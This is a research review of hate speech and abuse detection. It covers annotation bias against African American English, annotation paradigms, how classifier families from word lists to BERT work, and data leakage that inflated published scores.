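In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem tested whether researchers should rely on annotators who know more about the subject, by comparing amateurs with feminist and anti-racism activists. The resulting dataset has 6,909 tweets, 2,876 of them relabelled from Waseem and Hovy's collection, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reports that the amateurs were more likely to call a tweet toxic, and that detectors trained on amateur labels performed worse.

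This is a reason to prefer experts, but it doesn't prove that they were right. Consistent labels are easier to learn, whether or not they are correct. If a group of activists with similar views all made the same mistakes, a model trained on their labels could still score high.

### African American English

In 2019, two teams found such a blind spot in the most popular Twitter datasets. Both studied African American English, a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. They identified it with a model by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, which estimates a tweet's dialect from its words and was trained on geolocated tweets and census data.

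Sap and colleagues trained neural classifiers on the 2017 tweet dataset from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues and on the one from Founta and colleagues, then compared the classifiers' errors on held-out tweets in each dialect.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| **2017 Davidson data** | | |
| Other tweets wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
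| **Founta data** | | |
| Other tweets wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Abusive, hateful or spam tweets passed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

On the Davidson data, the classifier was more accurate for African American English, even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in that dialect that weren't labelled offensive. Its errors came to 5.7% of all the tweets in that dialect, so those not labelled offensive made up at most about 12% (0.057 / 0.463). Annotators must therefore have labelled at least about 88% of the African American English tweets in the test set as offensive.

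The false alarm rates also take the crowdworkers' labels as the truth, so the real rates may be even worse than the table suggests.

Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. The classifier trained on the Davidson data gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, against 19% for tweets in White-aligned English. When they grouped tweets by the race users had reported in a survey, the gap was smaller, at 20% for African American users against 14% for White users. This makes sense, since African Americans don't write every tweet in the dialect.

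Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber used five datasets to train simpler classifiers based on words and short phrases. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language was strongly associated with either Black or White Americans.

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
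| Waseem and Hovy | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem's activists | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The activists' labels led to fewer flags overall, but the ratio was just as lopsided, so their expertise on racism and sexism had not removed the problem.

Nobody had checked which of the tweets were abusive, so these rates show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong. The gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. To test this, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same word. They did this for a variant of a racial slur that many African Americans use casually and for a common sexist insult. They conclude that the disparities tend to persist, but the results are more mixed. The classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta data flagged nearly every tweet with either word, whoever wrote it, and the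 groups differed mainly in which negative label their tweets got.

The two words account for no more than about a quarter of the gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of White-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. The words appear in at most 4% of Black-aligned tweets and at least 0.5% of White-aligned ones, so they can explain at most 3.5 of those points. Other features of the dialect or its topics must account for the rest. In a follow-up on the Founta data, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that certain topics were both disproportionately associated with African American English and labelled abusive.

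Waseem and others objected in 2018 that annotators should not have been able to mark the reclaimed slur as offensive, because it is ordinary among speakers of the dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber agree that a detector shouldn't penalise African Americans for using it, but ask what should happen when a white user directs it at a black user. A label based only on the text can't be right in both cases.

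### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues tried to correct the labels by giving annotators more information. They had crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet and different workers for each version of the task. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

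| | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. They may have happened because workers understood the tweets better, or because workers wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About 75% of the workers were White. The researchers didn't train a new classifier on the revised labels, so the experiment shows that instructions can change labels but doesn't show that they would make a detector fair.

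Later research looked more closely at the annotators. A 2022 study by Sap and colleagues examined how annotators' beliefs about race affect their ratings of the dialect. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) objects that comparing questionnaires with labels reveals little about how workers reach their decisions.

Recruiting annotators from the groups concerned is another possible correction, but it wouldn't always make detectors more lenient. *Modeling subjectivity* cites a study of news comments in which African American and LGBTQ raters saw more toxicity than other raters. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend such recruitment. Because it asks people to read abuse aimed at their own group, they also recommend proper pay, content warnings and mental-health support.

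### One rule or many opinions?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should decide in advance whether annotators will all apply one definition or give their own opinions. In the first approach, called prescriptive annotation, detailed guidelines set out the definition and annotators put personal opinion aside. In the second, called descriptive annotation, the dataset records how annotators' opinions differ.

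They illustrated the contrast with 60 annotators in three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

As in the German study, the short definition did not help. The low kappas exaggerate how much people usually disagree, because the researchers deliberately chose tweets on which earlier annotators had split. But this makes the 0.78 more impressive, since the guidelines produced it on difficult cases. Such agreement shows that people applied the same rule, but it doesn't show that the rule was good.

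The prescriptive approach best suits a platform that already has a content policy and needs a detector to enforce it. Disagreement between annotators then means that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, and either can be fixed. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record which guideline supports each label, a link that is otherwise lost. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose the rules, possibly without consulting the people they affect, and that rules change. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have revised their policies on transphobic speech, which could leave a dataset with labels based on rules that no longer exist.

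Descriptive annotation suits someone who wants to know how many people would object to a comment, or which comments divide opinion. Doing it well is expensive because it takes many annotators to represent a population. One study cited by Röttger and colleagues collected opinions from 641 people, but on only 15 texts. With descriptive annotation, it is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless error.

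Many of the best-known datasets follow neither the descriptive nor the prescriptive approach properly. Röttger and colleagues judge that Waseem and Hovy's data and the 2017 Davidson data fit neither, and that OLID and the Founta data lean towards the prescriptive approach but lack comprehensive guidelines. The labels in such datasets mix the researchers' definition with the annotators' opinions in unknown proportions.

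### Keeping every vote

Whichever approach researchers choose, they have good reason to release each annotator's judgement, because nobody can recover the individual votes from a majority label. With three annotators, the majority also depends partly on chance. If 40% of people would call a comment abusive, a majority of three people picked at random will label it abusive about 35% of the time.

It is less clear whether detectors improve when they learn from the separate votes. One common method, "soft labels", replaces a yes or no with a proportion, so two votes out of three become a target of 0.67. The other trains one model with a separate output for each annotator. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither method changed macro F1 much for their fine-tuned models. Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous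 ones. No model reliably predicted which comments people would disagree about.

On HateXplain, soft labels made no significant difference, and separate outputs for each annotator reduced accuracy on disputed posts from 58% to 55%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution must lie in how researchers collect labels. That may be right, but their test put these methods at a disadvantage. They scored every model against the majority label, so a model that learned a minority's view would be marked wrong. They also averaged the outputs for 106 annotators, which, as they acknowledge, can hide minority views.

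### What disagreement does to a score

Detectors make most of their mistakes where people disagree. On HateXplain, a standard model was right on 80% of the posts that all annotators labelled the same way, 58% of those they disagreed on, and 69% overall. If the disputed posts had been left out, as they are in nine of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' review, the same model would have scored 11 points higher.

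Detectors with similar scores can also make opposite kinds of error. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's main test, the language model GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro F1 of 0.80 and the best conventionally fine-tuned model 0.77. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress that all three annotators had accepted, while the fine-tuned models missed more of the implied sexism. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83–85% of the time with the two annotators who saw the most sexism and only 73% with the third, a difference that a single score against the majority label doesn't show.

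In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues measured how well detectors match the judgements of individual people. They estimated the answer each annotator would give consistently, leaving out slips and changes of mind, and scored detectors against those answers instead of the combined label. Mitchell Gordon told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that models seem to get "almost perfect scores" on the usual tests. The adjusted AUC for toxicity was 0.73, according to the blog post *How We Feel When AI Flags Toxic Speech*. A detector that gives everyone the same answer could not reach 1 on this measure, because people disagree.

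In the Arabic data, the three annotators were unanimous on 65.9% of comments and split two to one on the rest. Even a detector that matched every majority label, and so had an F1 of 100%, would differ from one of the three votes on each split comment, or 11% of all votes.

On data like these, with classes of similar size, an F1 near 95% would mean that about 95% of a detector's decisions matched the majority label. The annotators matched it only 89% of the time on average, even though their own votes helped to decide it. Such a score is possible and not necessarily suspicious. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a model can exceed the agreement between annotators, contrary to a common belief. If two annotators are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree with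 each other on 82% of texts, but a perfect detector agrees with each of them on 90%.

That defence works only if the disagreements are random mistakes around a correct answer, and most of those in the Arabic data don't seem to be. Annotators who saw a comment twice gave the same answer 93% of the time, while any two annotators agreed on only 77% of comments. The repeat test covered just 96 comments, and some people may have remembered their first answer, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the annotators held different and fairly stable views. A detector that scored 95% on this data would have learned either what the majority of three particular people considered abusive or which words and topics happened to go with their labels. In either case, a moderator could not tell from the score how often other people would agree with the detector.

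## How do the main families of trained classifiers work?

A classifier has to turn each text into numbers before it can learn from it. Researchers have mostly used four families: word lists, linear models built on n-grams, neural networks trained for the task, and transformers already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The disguised spelling in the comment "Sam, you are an id1ot" causes a slightly different problem for each family.

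### Word lists

A simple word-list filter splits the comment into five words and checks each against the list. "Idiot" is probably on the list, but "id1ot" isn't, so the comment gets through. The edit-distance method of Sood, Antin and Churchill would catch "id1ot", but "idiom" is also one character away from "idiot", so the method could flag harmless comments that contain "idiom".

A program can also build the list from labelled data. In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) calculated, for each word found in more than 10 training comments (more than 100 for their largest dataset), the share of comments containing it that were abusive. A new comment's score is the highest share among its words. If 150 of the 200 training comments containing "idiot" were abusive, "Sam, you are an idiot" scores at least 0.75. "Id1ot" can affect the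 score only if that exact spelling appears in enough training comments.

This crude method had an AUC of 0.93 on personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, but only 0.62 on comments from a Greek sports site. It probably did well on Wikipedia because much of the abuse there is explicit. A word list can't detect an insult made of ordinary words, and it gives a slur the same score whether the writer is attacking someone, quoting an attacker or using the slur in a reclaimed sense among friends.

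### Linear models on n-grams

A linear model turns the comment into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. Of the five three-character runs in "id1ot", only the first (_id) and the last (ot_) also occur in "idiot", so changing one character in a short word does a lot of damage. Logistic regression adds up the weights of the runs in the comment and converts the total into a probability:

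P(abusive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In the simplest version, each x is 1 if the comment contains that run and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is a weight, and b is a starting value, which is usually negative because most comments are clean. Suppose b is −2 and the weights are 0.3 for "you", 0.2 for _id, 0.1 for ot_ and 4.0 in total for the three middle runs of "idiot". All other weights are zero, except in the last row of this table, where the training data included "id1ot" often enough to give its middle runs a total weight of 2.6.

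| Spelling | z | P(abusive) |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| "id1ot", new to the model | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| "id1ot", common in the training data | 1.2 | 0.77 |

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. It usually includes a penalty for large weights, so that a run found in only two or three abusive comments doesn't become decisive. A linear support vector machine computes the same kind of sum but chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the classes.

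An advantage of these models is that researchers can read their weights. *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020) reports that in one version of its toxic comment model, "you" had about the same weight as some severe slurs. The paper treats this as an error caused by the words that appear near "you". That is partly right, but "you" is also useful evidence, since people who insult someone directly tend to use it. The paper's other example, "wasted", is a clearer problem because it can mean "squandered" or "drunk", and a linear model has only one weight for both.

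The model also makes little use of word order when it adds up its evidence. "Sam, you are no idiot" contains every run that made "Sam, you are an idiot" look abusive. Adding pairs of words as features helps with "no idiot", but not with a negation six words before the insult.

### Neural networks trained on the task

Most of the neural networks that followed start by replacing each word with an embedding, a list of numbers like those Djuric and colleagues used. Similar words have similar embeddings, so a network that has learned from "idiot" can also recognise "fool", even if "fool" is rare in the labelled data. The networks differ in how they combine the embeddings.

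A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters along the comment. Each filter is a set of weights that scores a short run of words, such as "you are an", and the network keeps each filter's highest score. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used 1,200 filters, covering runs of one to four words, on Wikipedia comments. A CNN works well for short insulting phrases, wherever they appear in the comment, but a filter four words wide can't connect words at opposite ends of a long sentence.

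A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words in order and updates a list of numbers, its memory, after each one. Gates, which are values between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. The network can therefore keep "no" in memory until it reaches "idiot". A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version with fewer gates. In a CNN-GRU, the filters first pick out short phrases, and a GRU then processes these in order.

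In a long comment, the memory may retain little of the opening words. Attention addresses this by calculating a weight for every word and taking a weighted average of the network's outputs:

comment = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h is the network's output at each word, and the weights a are positive and add up to 1. In the comment about Sam, a well-trained network might put 0.7 of the weight on the insult and divide the remaining 0.3 among the other four words.

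Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested what attention and word order each contribute. These are the AUC scores with the larger of their two Greek training sets.

| How the model combines the words | Wikipedia attacks | Greek sports comments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of embeddings | 0.928 | 0.769 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.971 | 0.786 |
| GRU | 0.977 | 0.794 |
| GRU with attention | 0.977 | 0.796 |

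On the Wikipedia data, weighting the words raised the score by over four points, and processing them in order added less than one more. Classifying this data seems to depend largely on finding the few words that matter.

Neural networks that take whole words as input handle disguised words poorly. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2018), in *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection*, point out that such networks usually give every unknown word the same embedding. "Id1ot" then gets the same embedding as a rare surname, and the network loses the spelling clue that character n-grams preserve. About 32% of the distinct words in their copy of Waseem and Hovy's tweets were missing from an English dictionary, compared with 14% in their Wikipedia data.

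Using only characters as the network's input did not solve this, and it lowered macro F1 on the tweets from 78.0 to 72.4. Mishra and colleagues had more success training a second network to predict a known word's embedding from its characters, then applying it to unknown words. For "w0m3n", it produced an embedding close to those of "woman" and "women".

They also added ordinary character n-grams, which Nobata and colleagues had found so effective in 2016, to the main network. The predicted embeddings worked as intended, but most of the improvement came from the n-grams. On the tweets, the n-grams raised macro F1 from 78.0 to 79.2, and the predicted embeddings raised it only to 79.4. On the Wikipedia comments, the n-grams added 0.6 to 1.0 points and the predicted embeddings about 0.1 at most.

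### Fine-tuned transformers

BERT splits rare words into pieces, so "id1ot" might become "id", "1" and "ot". Each piece starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that BERT updates in a series of layers. In each layer, attention calculates how relevant every piece is to every other and mixes their numbers accordingly. By the last layer, "wasted" has different numbers in "wasted money" and "wasted at the party", whereas a fixed embedding would give it the same numbers in both. The numbers for the pieces of "id1ot" can also reflect nearby words such as "you are an", which often come before an insult.

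BERT first learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another, as *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) explains. Researchers then add a classification layer and fine-tune the model on labelled comments. This can make a few thousand labels more useful because the model doesn't have to learn English from them.

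Word pieces have a drawback similar to character n-grams. *ToxCCIn* (2021) describes a BERT-based model that gave the ending "nt" of a misspelled "magnificent" a toxicity score of 0.98, probably because "ignorant" and "arrogant" have the same ending. The model also treated "brown" as the most toxic word in several test sentences. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a transformer the same sort of shortcut that a linear model learns, but the shortcut is harder to find because the transformer has no list of weights to read.

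BERT's original training text was also fairly polite. For *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued the hidden-word training on nearly 1.5 million Reddit comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. This took 18 days on one graphics processor and required no labels for individual comments. Only about 17% of the comments contained a word from a list of offensive terms, so the model could also learn from plenty of hostile text without obvious insults.

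The retraining changed the model's word predictions. BERT's top three completions for a sentence beginning "Women are" were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults about intelligence. Caselli and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the same data five times and averaged the macro F1 scores.

| Test set | BERT | HateBERT | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
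| OffensEval 2019 (offensive) | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.6 |
| AbusEval (abusive) | 0.727 | 0.765 | 3.8 |
| HatEval (hateful) | 0.480 | 0.516 | 3.6 |

AbusEval uses the same tweets as OffensEval but doesn't count untargeted swearing as abuse. The gain on OffensEval is no larger than the normal variation between runs, while the gains on the other two datasets are well above it. This makes sense if BERT already recognised swearing but was worse at detecting other hostility.

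Both models scored poorly on HatEval. BERT's F1 on the hateful class was 0.633, which means its F1 on the other tweets was only about 0.33. Flagging every tweet would have done almost as well on the hateful class, with an F1 of 0.59.

Caselli and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on the others. HateBERT did better in four of the six combinations, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, but about three points worse in the two where it was fine-tuned on HatEval. They acknowledge another bias, which is that one banned community devoted to mocking fat people had an outsized influence on the model.

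### Gains over character n-grams

These families must be run on the same test to be compared fairly. *Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter* (Lee, Yoon and Jung, 2018) did this with the 70,904 tweets from the Founta dataset that could still be downloaded. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) used Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and the 2017 Davidson tweets. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (Gao and Huang, 2017) used 1,528 comments from Fox News. In the table, "neural" means the best single network given only the comment.

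| Test | Measure | N-grams | Neural | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, six labels (van Aken) | Macro F1 | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.7 |
| Davidson tweets (van Aken) | Macro F1 | 0.764 | 0.791 | 2.7 |
| Founta tweets (Lee) | Weighted F1 | 0.783 | 0.805 | 2.2 |
| Fox News comments (Gao) | F1 | 0.504 | 0.499 | −0.5 |
| Wikipedia attacks (Pavlopoulos) | AUC | 0.967 | 0.977 | 1.0 |
| Greek sports comments (Pavlopoulos) | AUC | 0.721 | 0.762 | 4.1 |

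In the first four rows of the table, the n-gram model is logistic regression on character n-grams. In the last two, it is the system of Wulczyn and colleagues, which could use word or character n-grams with either logistic regression or a small neural network. The table leaves out the well-known neural results of Badjatiya and colleagues and of Agrawal and Awekar because experimental mistakes inflated their scores.

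These gains are modest, and the comparisons are slightly biased towards neural models. Van Aken and colleagues compared ten neural variants with one character model, so the best neural score was more likely to be high by chance. On threats, the rarest label in their data, the character model had an F1 of 0.74 and their strongest network had 0.71.

On the Founta data, Lee and colleagues averaged scores over four classes, one of which was spam. The best network's F1 was higher than the character model's by 0.09 on spam, 0.03 on abusive tweets and 0.02 on hateful ones. Weighted by class size, the difference on spam accounts for more than half of the overall gain. Both models missed most hateful tweets, with the character model catching 18% and the network 21%.

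More data could help almost as much as a better model. On the Greek comments, switching from n-grams to a GRU with attention added 4.1 points, and training the same network on a larger set added another 3.4. The network tested on the Fox News dataset gained nothing, probably because the dataset was tiny.

The best comparison for BERT comes from OffensEval 2019. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) reported results for three simple models of their own alongside the teams' results in *SemEval-2019 Task 6*. Caselli and colleagues later used the same 860 test tweets.

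| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.690 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.750 |
| CNN | 0.800 |
| BERT, average of five runs | 0.803 |
| HateBERT, average of five runs | 0.809 |
| BERT, winning team | 0.829 |

Caselli and colleagues started from the same version of BERT as the winning team, but the two scores were 2.6 points apart. BERT's advantage over the CNN therefore ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points, depending on who fine-tuned it. The winning score was also the best of 104 entries, so some of the difference may be luck. BERT's lead over the support vector machine is much larger, but the support vector machine used single words, so the comparison doesn't measure how much BERT improves on character n-grams.

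In another part of the same competition, teams had to decide whether an offensive tweet had a target. A keyword filter won with a macro F1 of 0.755, although the team behind it had come 76th in the main task. This is weak evidence against neural networks, because only 27 of the 240 test tweets had no target, and that class counted for half of the score. Classifying a few tweets differently could therefore have changed the winner.

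By 2020, nearly all the top systems used transformers. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ten best English systems all used BERT or close relatives of it, such as RoBERTa, sometimes combined with older networks. The top 59 teams scored within two points of each other, probably partly because of how the organisers built the test. Four models, one of them BERT, had selected 2,500 of the 2,807 clean test tweets, and nobody checked these by hand. Tweets that BERT and three other models have labelled clean are likely to be easy for another BERT. The ranking is good evidence that transformers had become the standard choice, but it gives little indication of how much better they were than a well-built n-gram model.

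BERT also lost on some tests. The best system at HatEval had a macro F1 of 0.651, far above the 0.480 that Caselli and colleagues got from BERT. According to Ramos, Batista and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive review on automatic hate speech detection*, the winner was a support vector machine. They list it under OffensEval 2019, but this must be a mix-up, because the organisers' report ranks that team 87th in the main task and the list includes a Spanish task that OffensEval didn't have. BERT's six-point win over a support vector machine on MetaHate, reported by Piot and colleagues, is probably more typical.

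### The errors that remain

Van Aken and colleagues combined all their linear and neural models into an ensemble. They then examined 200 comments it missed and 200 false alarms from Wikipedia, and all 113 of its mistakes on the hate speech class in the Davidson tweets. One comment can fall under several error categories.

| | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed abuse** | | |
| No common swear word or hateful word | 50% | 18% |
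| Rare, misspelled or disguised words | 30% | 43% |
| Doubtful label | 23% | 9% |
| Rhetorical question | 21% | 10% |
| Metaphor or comparison | 16% | 0% |
| Sarcasm or irony | 11% | 0% |
| **False alarms** | | |
| Contains a swear word | 60% | 77% |
| Doubtful label | 53% | 10% |
| Quotes or mentions abuse | 17% | 8% |
| Rare, misspelled or disguised words | 8% | 17% |

Half of the abusive Wikipedia comments that the ensemble missed contained no obviously abusive word, as when someone compares a woman to a horse. The share was lower on Twitter because Davidson and colleagues had collected only tweets that contained a listed term. Many false alarms involved people swearing at themselves or reporting that they had deleted an abusive comment. Disguised words still often caused misses, even though the ensemble included character n-grams and embeddings built from parts of words.

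Van Aken and colleagues thought the detector was right in 53% of its supposed false alarms on Wikipedia. But they reread only comments where the detector and the label disagreed. Some of the comments the detector was counted as getting right must also have doubtful labels, and finding those would lower its score. The analysis therefore shows that the labels were unreliable, but not that the detector was better than its score.

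Transformers should help with some of these errors, especially those caused by words with several meanings, but they can't recover information that isn't in the text. *ToxCCIn* found that a major cause of missed abuse was that the model lacked information from outside the comment, such as whom the comment was aimed at. Reclaimed slurs raise the same problem.

### Conversations and user histories

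An obvious remedy is to give the classifier the comment's context as well. Gao and Huang describe a Fox News comment that a female politician "would never say NO". Read alone, it seems to be about her politics, but the headline above it is about a rape law. They labelled every comment in ten discussion threads, judging 435 comments hateful, and gave their models the headline and the commenter's username as extra input.

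| Input | Logistic regression, F1 | LSTM with attention, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.517 | 0.499 |
| Comment and username | 0.518 | 0.489 |
| Comment and headline | 0.523 | 0.548 |
| All three | 0.542 | 0.532 |

Adding the headline raised the network's F1 by nearly five points, but the dataset had only ten headlines. Gao and Huang used ten-fold cross-validation and don't say whether they kept each thread within one fold. If they didn't, the model could have learned which headlines attract hateful comments rather than how a headline changes a comment's meaning. Testing on threads excluded from training would show whether the gain came from this.

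Lee and colleagues tried something similar on a much larger dataset by adding the tweet that each tweet replied to or quoted, but the extra text made no reliable difference. Weighted F1 moved from 0.783 to 0.784 for the CNN and from 0.804 to 0.801 for the GRU. On hateful tweets, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.31 for the CNN but fell from 0.29 to 0.26 for the GRU.

This is weaker evidence against context than it seems. Most tweets in a dataset may be clear without context, so even a model that used it perfectly would gain little on average. If annotators judged each tweet alone, a model that used the conversation to detect a veiled insult would be marked wrong. Systems may also get less context than people do. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), some annotators had the title of the discussion, but the context-aware systems had only the preceding comment. A fairer test would use comments whose labels change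 when annotators read the whole conversation.

Classifiers have scored better when given user histories. Mishra and colleagues report that adding profiles based on users' online communities led to the best results yet on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. But this dataset is an especially poor test of the idea because so few people wrote its racist tweets (only five in the copy they downloaded). To show that histories help, researchers would need to test classifiers on people who don't appear in the training data.

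User histories could in principle help classifiers interpret reclaimed words, since they provide evidence about who is speaking. They also make it easier to penalise someone for old posts. A site that used them would have to decide whether a harmless comment should be more likely to be removed if its author has a bad record.

### Trained encoders in 2025 and 2026

BERT and similar models are called encoders because they turn text into numbers for a classifier instead of generating a reply. Ramos and colleagues counted 14 studies from 2023 that used transformers, up from five in 2021, and concluded that these models consistently beat the alternatives. But their review includes exceptions, such as logistic regression that uses BERT's numbers as features, and networks that combine a CNN with an LSTM. Like Jahan and Oussalah's review, it mostly compares scores that researchers reported for their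 own systems.

Encoders remained in use after that, but they were no longer clearly the best option. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's 2026 test on Arabic comments, the best encoder scored three points below GPT-5.6 Terra. The test covered only one task in one language, and a site that wants a small model it can run itself may accept that deficit.

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women), found that its classifiers still missed toxic comments, especially those with disguised spellings or expressions specific to the fans' culture. Insider slang also made it harder to identify whom a comment was attacking. A model can learn such slang from new labelled examples, but fans can always invent more.

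## Which published scores were inflated by mistakes in the experiments?

Two of the best-known scores on Waseem and Hovy's tweets came from models that had already learned from the test tweets. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets* (Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reported an F1 of 0.930. *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (Agrawal and Awekar, 2018) reported 0.90 to 0.96 for racism and sexism. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) ran both teams' code and got nearly the same results, then corrected one step in each experiment and ran it again.

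| F1 | Badjatiya, original | Badjatiya, corrected | Agrawal, original | Agrawal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.1 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 88.3 |
| Racist | 94.0 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 75.0 |
| Sexist | 89.3 | 60.9 | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| Macro average | 93.1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |
| Weighted average | 94.6 | 80.7 | 94.4 | 84.3 |

The last row almost certainly shows weighted averages, although Arango and colleagues call them "micro" averages. Micro-averaged precision and recall must be equal when every tweet has one label, and theirs differ.

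### Learning features from the test tweets

In Badjatiya and colleagues' best system, an LSTM first learned an embedding for each word from the labelled tweets. The researchers then averaged the embeddings in each tweet and gave the result to gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They used ten-fold cross-validation for the trees, but they had trained the LSTM on all the tweets and their labels, including those held out to test the trees.

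Suppose "capsicum" appears in only one tweet, which is sexist and ends up in the test set. While training on that tweet, the LSTM moves the embedding of "capsicum" closer to the embeddings of words common in sexist tweets. The trees learn from the training tweets that such embeddings indicate sexism. They can then classify the test tweet correctly, even though "capsicum" appears in none of their training tweets.

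The original results contained clues to the mistake. The LSTM alone had an F1 of 0.804. Averaging its embeddings and adding the trees raised the score by almost 13 points, even though averaging discards word order. Embeddings that started out random also scored higher (0.930) than GloVe embeddings pretrained on two billion tweets (0.848). This surprised Badjatiya and colleagues, but it makes more sense if the random embeddings had overfitted to the labels, including those of the test tweets.

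All six of their combinations of a network and trees scored 2.4 to 12.6 points higher than the same network alone. Arango and colleagues corrected only the best of these six scores. If all six combinations were built the same way, the other five scores are probably inflated too.

The correction removes most of the paper's main result, a lead of about 18 points over n-grams. The corrected weighted F1 is 80.7, about the same as for the LSTM alone and slightly below the 81.6 that Badjatiya and colleagues got from a support vector machine using word frequencies.

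Five months before Arango and colleagues, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* that the LSTM's training data included the test set. They built a similar system that started from GloVe embeddings, and it had a weighted F1 of 82.4, compared with 83.8 for logistic regression on character n-grams.

### Copying tweets before the split

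Agrawal and Awekar tripled the number of abusive posts by copying them. They wrote that they did this "in the training data", but their code copied posts in the whole dataset before splitting it. Readers could not have found this mistake from the paper's description.

How much could copying alone raise a score? Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hateful tweets. Tripling them gives 3,000 copies, and a random 15% test set gets about 450 of these. Arango and colleagues calculated the probability that an original tweet has copies on both sides of the split:

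P(both sides) = 3p(1 − p)² + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.38, where p = 0.15

The first term covers one copy in the test set and two in training, and the second covers two in the test set and one in training. They then imagined a program that flags a test tweet only if the training set contains an identical one. They took 38% as its recall and, with equal numbers of hateful and clean tweets after copying, calculated an average F1 of 66%.

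The appendix derives the 38% correctly, but this figure isn't the program's recall. Nearly all of the other 62% of hateful tweets have no copy in the test set, so the program has no chance to miss them. Recall should count only the 450 copies that are in the test set. One of these has no twin in training only if both other copies also landed in the test set:

Recall = 1 − 0.15² = 0.98

The program would therefore flag about 440 of the 450 copies, and its average F1 would be about 99%. This recalculation is not in the paper, and it strengthens the case against the published scores. With the five-fold cross-validation that Agrawal and Awekar used, the program's recall would be 96%. When Arango and colleagues reran the flawed experiment, recall was 96% for racist tweets and 97% for sexist ones, about what recognising copies would achieve.

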